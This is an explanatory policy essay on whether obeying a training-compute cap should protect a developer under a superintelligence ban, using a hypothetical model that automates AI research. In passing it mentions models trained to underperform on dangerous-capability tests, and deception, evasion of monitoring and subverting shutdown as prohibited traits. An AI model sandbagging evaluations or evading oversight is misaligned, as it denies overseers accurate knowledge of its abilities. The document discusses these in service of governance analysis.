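# Compute caps as a safe harbor or rebuttable presumption under a superintelligence ban

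## A developer under the limit whose system nears superintelligence

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids developing or deploying superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Some proposed bans also include a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train a system. A developer could obey the cap and still come close to building superintelligence. A legislature can treat compliance with the cap as a complete defense (a safe harbor), as shifting the burden of proof (a rebuttable presumption), or as no protection at all.

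Suppose a country caps training compute at 10^25 operations. A developer trains a general-purpose model with 8×10^24, four-fifths of the limit, and reports the figure honestly. Tests then show that the model can do most of the developer's AI research. The developer has complied with the cap, but it is much less clear whether it has complied with the ban.

The model in this case has a precursor capability, an ability that a law treats as a sign that superintelligence is near. It need not be superintelligent itself, and may still do worse than people at many things. The standard example of a precursor capability is automating AI research, because a developer can set such a model to work on its own successor. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) puts models that can substantially aid in developing a catastrophic system in the same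 class as models that could cause the catastrophe directly. He adds that companies may find the first kind especially tempting to build, because the danger in automated research is harder to see. A statute would have to specify how much of a laboratory's research a model must be able to do before it counts as "close", and "most" is only one possible threshold.

### Training compute and why lawmakers count it

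Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

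Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week gets through about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate the developer in the case needed some 42,000 chip-weeks, say 4,200 chips for ten weeks, and would have reached the cap after another two and a half. (Real training runs get less than the maximum out of a chip, so the true numbers would be higher.)

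There is no agreed standard for what counts toward total training compute. Most estimates cover only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large and general body of data, and leave out the fine-tuning that follows. Heim and Koessler recommend this narrower count, partly because many companies may fine-tune the same model and each would have to measure again. The European Union's AI Act counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Adding 14% would raise the developer's total from 8×10^24 to roughly 9.1×10^24 FLOP, still under the cap. Suppose, though, that the 8×10^24 already includes everything, so the total is not in dispute.

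Lawmakers like to set limits by training compute largely because developers can calculate it before a large run begins, since they have to reserve the chips and data in advance. Regulators can check the figure afterwards without reading the developer's code, for instance against the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold affects rich companies but not university groups.

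Capabilities are much harder to regulate in advance than compute. A capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, needs a system to test, and by then the developer has already spent the money and built the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists further difficulties: evaluators have no standard method, two competent teams can reach different conclusions, a developer can train a model to underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, and proving that a model lacks an ability is far harder than proving that it has one. In the running case, the developer could have shown a regulator its planned FLOP total months ahead, but not the model's skill at research.

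A compute limit is relevant because compute is related to capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Compute is less closely tied to practical abilities, because some of these appear abruptly as models grow. The relationship also changes over time, as more efficient algorithms produce more capability from the same compute.

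For that reason both works recommend compute as a first filter. Models that cross the threshold should be examined more closely, and the developer's obligations should then depend on the results of evaluations. The EU's law follows roughly this pattern. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may continue. Much more depends on the threshold under a cap, because training above it is illegal and, if the law has no other rule, nobody has to examine a system trained below it, like the one in this case.

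### Bans on an outcome and bans on an input

A ban can forbid systems based on what they can do (an outcome-defined ban) or forbid ways of making systems based on what goes into them, usually training compute (an input-defined ban).

The current demand for a prohibition first defined the ban by the outcome to be prevented, superintelligence. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the Superintelligence Statement, which Bloomberg Law covered the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most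 cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported a total of over 50,000. The Center's 2023 open letter had acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI but had not asked for a ban.

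The Statement is a single sentence with no compute figure, no test for when a developer has come too close to superintelligence, and no penalty. Anyone who wants to turn it into law has to add these. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but it proposes limits on training compute rather than on capability. The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because, they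 argue, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The developer in the running case would have used eight times the permitted compute. A lower cap makes such cases rarer, but the same question arises if someone trains a surprisingly able model with 8×10^23 FLOP.

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, also wants a hard limit, though a far higher one. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes, in the chapter "How to not build AGI," an initial cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model output, along with a limit on how fast models run. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk." He accepts it because rival states have to be able to check each other, and they can check a count of operations more easily than a judgment about intelligence. He also concedes that better algorithms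 may eventually call for a lower limit or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

Only some of these laws leave open whether compliance protects the developer. If a law contains only an outcome rule, there is no cap to comply with. The court has to decide what the system can do, and the developer's compute total is one piece of evidence among others. If a law contains only a cap, and the cap has no aim beyond limiting large training runs, the developer has not broken the law, because its total of 8×10^24 is below the cap of 10^25.

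The case is harder when one law contains both a superintelligence ban and a compute cap. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would outlaw systems able to automate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would also pause work on systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). If such a law does not say how the two rules relate, a prosecutor would argue that both apply and that obeying one does not excuse breaking the other. The developer would answer that the legislature chose a number so that companies could know where the danger starts, and that a specific rule should prevail over a vague one. The prosecutor seems to have the stronger argument where the rules have different purposes,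 such as a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The developer's argument becomes stronger if the statute presents the cap as its measure of how close to superintelligence anyone may go.

The other difficult law has only a cap in its operative text but adopts it to serve a wider purpose. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. A developer that trained such a model beneath a treaty's limit would comply with the limit but defeat its purpose. Barnett, who builds on their draft, says any such regime depends on models trainable below the threshold remaining non-dangerous. In the running case, that condition has failed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so a cap is unlikely to keep the condition true indefinitely.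 Barnett proposes lowering the threshold, which would catch the next developer but doesn't settle what to do about this one.

### Three answers

Under a safe harbor, proof that training compute stayed within the cap conclusively protects the developer from liability under the superintelligence ban. Under a rebuttable presumption, the same proof requires the court to treat the developer as having complied with the ban unless the other side brings sufficient evidence to the contrary. Residual outcome liability makes a developer liable for building the forbidden system, or coming close to building it, even if it obeyed every compute limit.

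The three rules differ in how a court can use the test results. Under a safe harbor, the results have no bearing on liability, and the parties can argue only about the FLOP count. Under a rebuttable presumption, the government would use the results to rebut the presumption, so much depends on how strong the evidence must be. Tests showing that a model can do most of a laboratory's research might persuade a judge that the developer more likely than not came too close to superintelligence, yet fall short of a stricter standard. Under residual outcome liability, the tests are the main evidence against the developer. The low compute total is no defense, though it may still help show that the company did not foresee the result.

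### Conviction, damages and orders to stop

Liability can mean several things, and a law that shields the developer from one of them may leave it exposed to another.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, and Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties extend to recklessness, which in general means consciously running a serious risk. The date of the tests therefore matters. Before them, a developer that had stayed a fifth below the cap could plausibly argue that it had no reason to expect such a capable model. Once the results are in, it knows how capable the model is, and if the law bans possessing or using such a system as well as developing it, each further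 day of possession or use is harder to excuse.

Civil damages compensate those a defendant has harmed, and the developer in this case has so far harmed nobody, so it would owe none yet. Damages still affect what companies expect to pay later. Aguirre proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A developer could avoid it by showing, for example, that its system is small in terms of compute. He calls this a safe harbor, but the developer would still face ordinary liability for fault, so the protection is weaker than the conclusive kind defined above. Aguirre doubts that liability is the right tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants regulators to prevent them instead.

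The third consequence is an order to stop training the model, stop running it or destroy it. Such an order is meant to prevent future harm, and a legislature can authorize it without requiring proof that anyone is to blame. Aguirre asks for legislation that would expressly let judges halt activities that endanger the public, and the Sanders and Casar bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If a model can already do AI research, only this one of the three consequences deals with the model itself.

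It may also come too late. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, and anyone with access to the files can copy them. Even if the developer deletes every copy, it may be unable to prove that to a suspicious foreign government.

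## What the proposed bans say about such a developer

The developer in the running case would probably violate the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, even though its 8×10^24 FLOP are below the bill's compute threshold. The other proposals lead to different results. Their thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and some restrict more than the size of a training run.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

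Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, S. 5493, in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with precursor capabilities, and temporarily pause advanced AI.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The developer's model probably meets neither. It is very good at AI research but may do worse than people at many other tasks, and skill at research doesn't by itself show that a model could disempower humanity.

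The answer would have been less clear under the summary that Sanders and Casar published before they introduced the bill. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that a little fine-tuning would bring the model to human level. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report on the introduced bill, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. By that description, a system that only matched people would not be covered.

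The precursor ban is a much bigger problem for the developer. It makes a system illegal if the system has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the text names six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

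A model that does most of a laboratory's AI research very likely has the first characteristic. The developer could object that it has not automated the process because "most" is not all, but the bill also covers a capacity to "greatly accelerate" research. As a rough estimate, if the model does its share of the work almost instantly and the staff do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast when the model's share is half and five times as fast when it is 80%. The real gain would be smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

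A fivefold speed-up is hard to describe as anything but great. A twofold one is more debatable. Reason raises the same question about an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. The bill's sponsors seem to take a broad view, since their press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. (Critics of the bill complain that such terms are too vague.)

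The prohibition covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, and deployment includes internal use. The developer would therefore violate it even if it used the model only in its own laboratory. Storing the model would count as possession. Investors who keep funding the work after learning the test results could also violate the prohibition.

The low compute total could still help the developer argue that it expected an ordinary model, because the criminal penalties extend to recklessness. That argument is weaker if the developer knew that comparable models were already doing much of other companies' research.

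Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. A prosecutor might use this language against a developer that planned a run to stay just under 10^25 FLOP. But merely choosing a smaller run looks more like obeying the threshold than circumventing it. The charge would be more plausible if the developer had split one large run into several and reported them separately.

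### What the 10^25 threshold does in the bill

The threshold defines the advanced AI systems that the pause covers. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

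At 8×10^24 FLOP, the developer is outside the pause and, if the charter rule uses the same definition, needs no charter. It can therefore train and sell ordinary models while its larger competitors wait. But the precursor ban applies to what a system can do, and none of the reported wording makes it depend on training compute, so being outside the pause is not a defense to it.

The earlier summary from Sanders and Casar contains no exemption for small training runs and no compute figure. The developer might point out that, according to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But this helps only with the pause, and in the same remarks Casar pointed to the separate ban on systems with precursor characteristics.

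The bill's rules for after the pause also count against reading 10^25 FLOP as a safe harbor, so only an express exemption would clearly protect the developer. A chartered company could lawfully train a model with 10^26 FLOP if the model had none of the prohibited characteristics, while a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would remain illegal if it could automate AI research. The threshold determines which companies need close supervision, and it would be odd for a court to treat it as proof that smaller systems are harmless.

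The developer might still be able to keep some version of its model. The Sanders and Casar summary has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and unauthorized cyberattacks, and reserves destruction for superintelligence. A model with a precursor capability is not yet superintelligent, so the department might order the developer to remove the model's research ability instead of deleting the model. This could be hard, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and a model that can't do these things is also much less useful for ordinary work.

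Congress may take up a narrower bill first. In November 2026 Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority and might attract Republican support. Reason notes that S. 5493 uses the term once and never defines it. Whether the developer in the running case complied with a skinny bill would depend on the definition. If the law covered any model that *can* do AI research, the developer would violate it as soon as training ended. If it covered only using AI to build a successor, the developer could keep the model and comply by not using it for that. A skinny bill might also have no compute threshold, in which case the developer could not cite one in its defense.

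### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The developer in the running case would be well over the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To see what the treaty does for a compliant developer, suppose instead that the surprising model took 8×10^23 FLOP.

This developer needs approval as well as training compute below the cap, because the treaty's approval and monitoring rules start at 10^22 FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip could do about that much computation in a year at full speed, so almost any serious attempt to train a large general-purpose model would come to the monitors' attention. If the developer never asked for approval, it has broken the rules regardless of what its model can do. If it got approval, it can argue that officials knew about the run and allowed it, but they approved a training plan when neither side knew what the model would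 be able to do.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the additional training that developers give a model after its initial run. Without this limit, someone could keep improving an existing powerful model without ever starting a large new run. The developer here could exceed the post-training limit while staying under the main one. If pre-training used 8×10^23 FLOP and fine-tuning added 14%, the high figure from Heim and Koessler, the fine-tuning would take 1.1×10^23 FLOP and would break the post-training limit if done in one run.

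The treaty also restricts research, including research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The abilities of a model trained with so little compute would probably come from better methods. If the developer discovered those methods itself, the research may have been illegal even though the training run was not. Using the finished model to develop its successor would raise the same problem. A developer that used only published methods and got an unexpectedly capable model is in a better position, at least until it uses the model for restricted research.

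The treaty has a procedure for changing its thresholds, so the parties could respond to such a model by lowering the limit to, say, 10^23 FLOP. The new limit would not apply to the original run unless the parties made it retroactive, and many countries' constitutions forbid retroactive criminal punishment. The model would also still exist, and dealing with it would require a rule about possessing or using dangerous models, or a government willing to use its other powers.

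A treaty mainly binds governments, which must then restrict the companies in their territory. National law would therefore determine whether a developer went to prison, paid a fine or merely had to stop. Unless the parties agreed on a common rule, one country could treat approval under the treaty as a complete defense while another treated it as one fact among many.

### Aguirre's caps and his separate safe harbor

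Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, 125 times what the developer used. The run would comply, so the remaining issue would be liability for any harm the model caused.

Aguirre's strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems would probably cover the developer's model, as long as the model can carry out long projects without much supervision. Suppose a customer uses the model to manage a hospital's computers and the model disables them. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to show that the model caused the damage. Under ordinary fault-based liability, it would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring similar behavior in a test.

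The developer can return to fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbor. One safe harbor depends on compute, but its threshold is at most 10^26 FLOP, at least ten times lower than the cap, so obeying the cap is not enough to qualify. A developer that trained a similar model with 8×10^26 FLOP, four-fifths of the cap, would still face strict liability.

The developer in the running case, at 8×10^24 FLOP, would qualify for the safe harbor if lawmakers set the line at 10^26 but not if they set it at 10^24, and Aguirre's formula allows either. Aguirre also counts the total compute behind a model's output. If the developer had trained its model on the answers of a much larger one, the larger model's training would presumably count as well, and the developer could lose the safe harbor without doing any more training of its own.

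The developer would owe nothing yet under either kind of liability, because its model has harmed nobody. The cap is too high to have stopped the run. The regulators and court orders that Aguirre also wants would have to prevent the developer from using the model to build a more dangerous one.

### Miotti and Wasil's cap, and ControlAI's ban

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision is a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems above a threshold that countries agree on. The developer's run would be legal under the cap if countries set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a government that wanted to act against the model would need some other rule. At 10^24, the run would be illegal even if the model turned out to be harmless.

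Miotti now leads ControlAI, a campaign group that asks governments to ban the development of superintelligence itself. Its *Superintelligent AI* presents this ban as the way to prevent a risk of human extinction. The basic demand sets no compute threshold, so a developer could not satisfy it by keeping a training run small.

ControlAI prefers this to a ban on data centers, and the running case illustrates one reason to. A ban on new data centers would not have stopped the developer from renting its roughly 4,200 chips in an existing one, but it would have blocked buildings meant for ordinary services unrelated to superintelligence.

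A law that forbids only finished superintelligence might apply too late to be enforced. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A model that can do most of a laboratory's AI research could reasonably count as one, but the law would not yet apply to it. To reach the developer earlier, lawmakers would have to forbid attempts to build superintelligence, or list precursor capabilities as S. 5493 does. If they forbade only attempts, the case against the developer would depend largely on whether it was trying to build superintelligence or had simply made a better model than it expected.

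The table gives the effect of each threshold on a developer that stays below it.

| Proposal | Threshold | Legal effect of staying under it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 | 10^25 FLOP for the temporary pause | The pause does not apply. The reported precursor ban has no compute condition. |
| Earlier summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar | None | Silent |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: training | 10^24 FLOP | The run still needs approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upward. Research restrictions also apply. |
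| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: post-training | 10^23 FLOP | The post-training limit is met, but the research restrictions still apply. |
| Aguirre: cap | 10^27 FLOP | The run is within the cap, but strict liability may apply. |
| Aguirre: liability safe harbor | At least ten times below the cap, so 10^26 FLOP or less | Ordinary fault-based liability replaces strict liability. |
| Miotti and Wasil | A figure for countries to agree on | The ban on larger systems does not apply. |
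| ControlAI's basic demand | None | Silent, since there is no threshold to obey |

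## How much a low compute figure shows about a system

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a system trained with little compute is unlikely to be very capable. If that is usually true, a low FLOP total is good evidence that a system is far from superintelligence, and a legislature has some reason to protect a developer who can prove that the total was low. But the same protection would cover dangerous systems if the assumption often failed. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it fails more often as a cap gets older, although researchers disagree about how quickly.

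### The compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. He added that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capability, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute the models took.

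*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes post-training, so the total is not low merely because it leaves out the later stages of training.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed all the models Kaplan described, and probably the strongest Claude models too. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, uses a guess of 3×10^26 for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. If that guess is right, a cap of 10^26 would have stopped Fable 5.0 but not most of the year's other Claude releases. The effect of a 10^25 cap is harder to work out because Kaplan gives only an upper bound, "under 10^26". That bound covers both a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the cap by a factor of nine, and one trained with 9×10^24, which would comply.

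The overestimates could lead a legislature to set a cap too high. Suppose it wants to stop any model as capable as a certain existing one, reads that the existing model took 3×10^26 FLOP, and sets the cap at 10^26 to leave a margin. If that model really took 8×10^25, the cap would permit another like it. This could easily happen. Nesov had guessed 3×10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure he concluded that several of them probably took less than 10^26.

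backslashN calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that training methods discovered in 2026 make compute go about three times as far, so a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0. On those figures a 10^25 cap keeps such a model out of reach by a factor of ten. The next question is how long a factor of ten lasts.

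### A sixfold gain each year

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has been improving about sixfold a year.

They first needed a way to compare old models with new ones. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because models soon score close to 100% on it. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

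score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once gives each model a single number. GPT-4o gets 1.77, for instance, and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

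The second step separates better methods from larger training runs. Ho and colleagues assume that capability depends on training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that one company trained with the same methods at several sizes, b stays constant, so the differences between the models reveal k. Three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and they gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for other models, and among those at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Put the other way round, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to about a sixth each year.

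After two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces what would take 36 times as much compute today, or 3.6×10^26 FLOP. To hold capability constant, a legislature would have to lower a 10^25 FLOP cap to about 2.8×10^23. The tenfold margin in Nesov's estimate would last about 15 months.

Suppose the legislature in the running case set its 10^25 FLOP cap two years before the developer began training. The developer's 8×10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 2.9×10^26 FLOP in the year the law passed. The developer would have used four-fifths of the permitted compute but gotten roughly 29 times the effective compute that the legislature meant to allow.

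Ho and colleagues also calculate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. So a cap that froze every training run at its present size might allow more than half of the usual progress, if research continued at its usual pace.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year. LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result the researchers distrust but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts an older, widely used estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

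| Gain per year | Basis | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after two years, in today's terms | Cap that would then hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3× | Older estimate | 9×10^25 | 1.1×10^24 |
| 6× | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 3.6×10^26 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 20× | LLaMA 3.1 alone | 4×10^27 | 2.5×10^22 |
| 50× | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 2.5×10^28 | 4×10^21 |

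### Whether small training runs gain as much

The calculation applies the same factor to training runs of every size. Ho and colleagues assume this because they lack the data to test it, and other researchers have evidence that it is wrong.

An earlier estimate was that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain experimentally. They replaced the components of a small modern model one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two each. Combined with the change to the modern type of network, they saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even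 after adding innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, or at most a factor of 1.5 a year.

The researchers trace most of the missing gain to innovations that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high error rate, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, the researchers attribute 88% of the gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations of this kind.

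This is good evidence that small runs have gained less than the usual estimates imply, but weaker evidence about how much large runs have gained, because the biggest model tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while frontier models have many billions. The study also covers only pre-training. Kaplan's disclosure fits the study's findings quite well, since innovations that favor large models would help most in runs approaching 10^26 FLOP.

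The dispute affects how fast a compute cap has to come down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If most techniques behave like this, each reduction in the cap moves developers to a scale where the next innovation helps them less. The 2.8×10^23 figure would then be stricter than necessary, because the second year's gain would be smaller than the first year's. A cap that starts low should also stay effective for longer than one that starts high. Davidson thinks scale dependence probably distorts companies' own measurements very little, because he guesses that they compare new methods with recent ones every few months.

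### Capability added after pre-training

A developer can also make a model more capable after pre-training, without adding to the pre-training compute total. Companies do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, adds the case of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped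 the weaker model first.

A pre-training FLOP count has the same gap as loss, though the two measure different things. The three models fall in the same order on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o3 scores 2.51. At their average value of k, a developer who relied only on a larger training run would need about 80 times the compute to get from GPT-4o's level to o3's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores started rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

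Lawmakers can narrow the gap by counting all training, as the EU does, along with the training of any larger model whose answers the new one learned from. But this counts every operation equally, even though some improve a model far more than others. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using much less compute. With an accurately counted total of 8×10^24 FLOP, the developer in the running case would have a model that performs like one trained with 4×10^25 FLOP if it used a fivefold technique, or 1.6×10^26 FLOP if it used a twentyfold one.

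Computation at the time of use can add further capability. A user can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or run it many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the user can recognize a correct solution, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed. AI research often suits this approach, because a researcher can run an experiment to test whether an idea works.

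Evaluators normally limit how much compute an AI agent may use on a test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising those limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and even how fast the frontier appears to be moving. A model could therefore look harmless in a test that allows little compute and come close to automating a laboratory's research in one that allows much more, although its training compute is the same in both. Aguirre's limit on how fast models run addresses part of this problem, but a cap on training compute alone does not.

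### Harmless systems above the cap, dangerous ones below it

A compute cap can forbid a harmless system because the developer used a lot of compute, which lawyers call over-inclusion, or permit a dangerous one because the developer used little, which they call under-inclusion.

A fixed compute threshold becomes more over-inclusive as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Few of them are likely to be close to superintelligence, and many will be ordinary commercial products less capable than the best models of the day. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

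A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading companies has to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. A superintelligence ban is meant to prevent a level of capability, so its cap has to fall as developers learn to reach that level with less compute. As the cap falls, it will forbid a growing number of harmless systems.

The running case is one example of under-inclusion, and specialized models provide others. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. Training such a tool takes very little compute compared with training a large language model, so it would fall below any practical cap. MegaSyn is nowhere near superintelligence, but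 S. 5493 lists help with designing chemical weapons among its precursor characteristics, so a law of that kind could forbid a system trained with a negligible fraction of 10^25 FLOP.

People are also more likely to notice when a cap blocks a harmless model than when it allows a dangerous one. A company barred from training a harmless model will complain and can ask for an exemption. Unless the law also requires tests below the cap, nobody has a comparable reason to report a dangerous model there, least of all its developer.

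### Using compute only to decide which systems to examine

Heim and Koessler and the George Washington article advise using compute only as a first filter, and these weaknesses support that advice. The link between compute and capability can be much looser for a filter than for a prohibition, because a developer flagged by mistake has to have the model evaluated but doesn't lose it. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Kaplan recommends something similar for loss. According to 凤凰网, he would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

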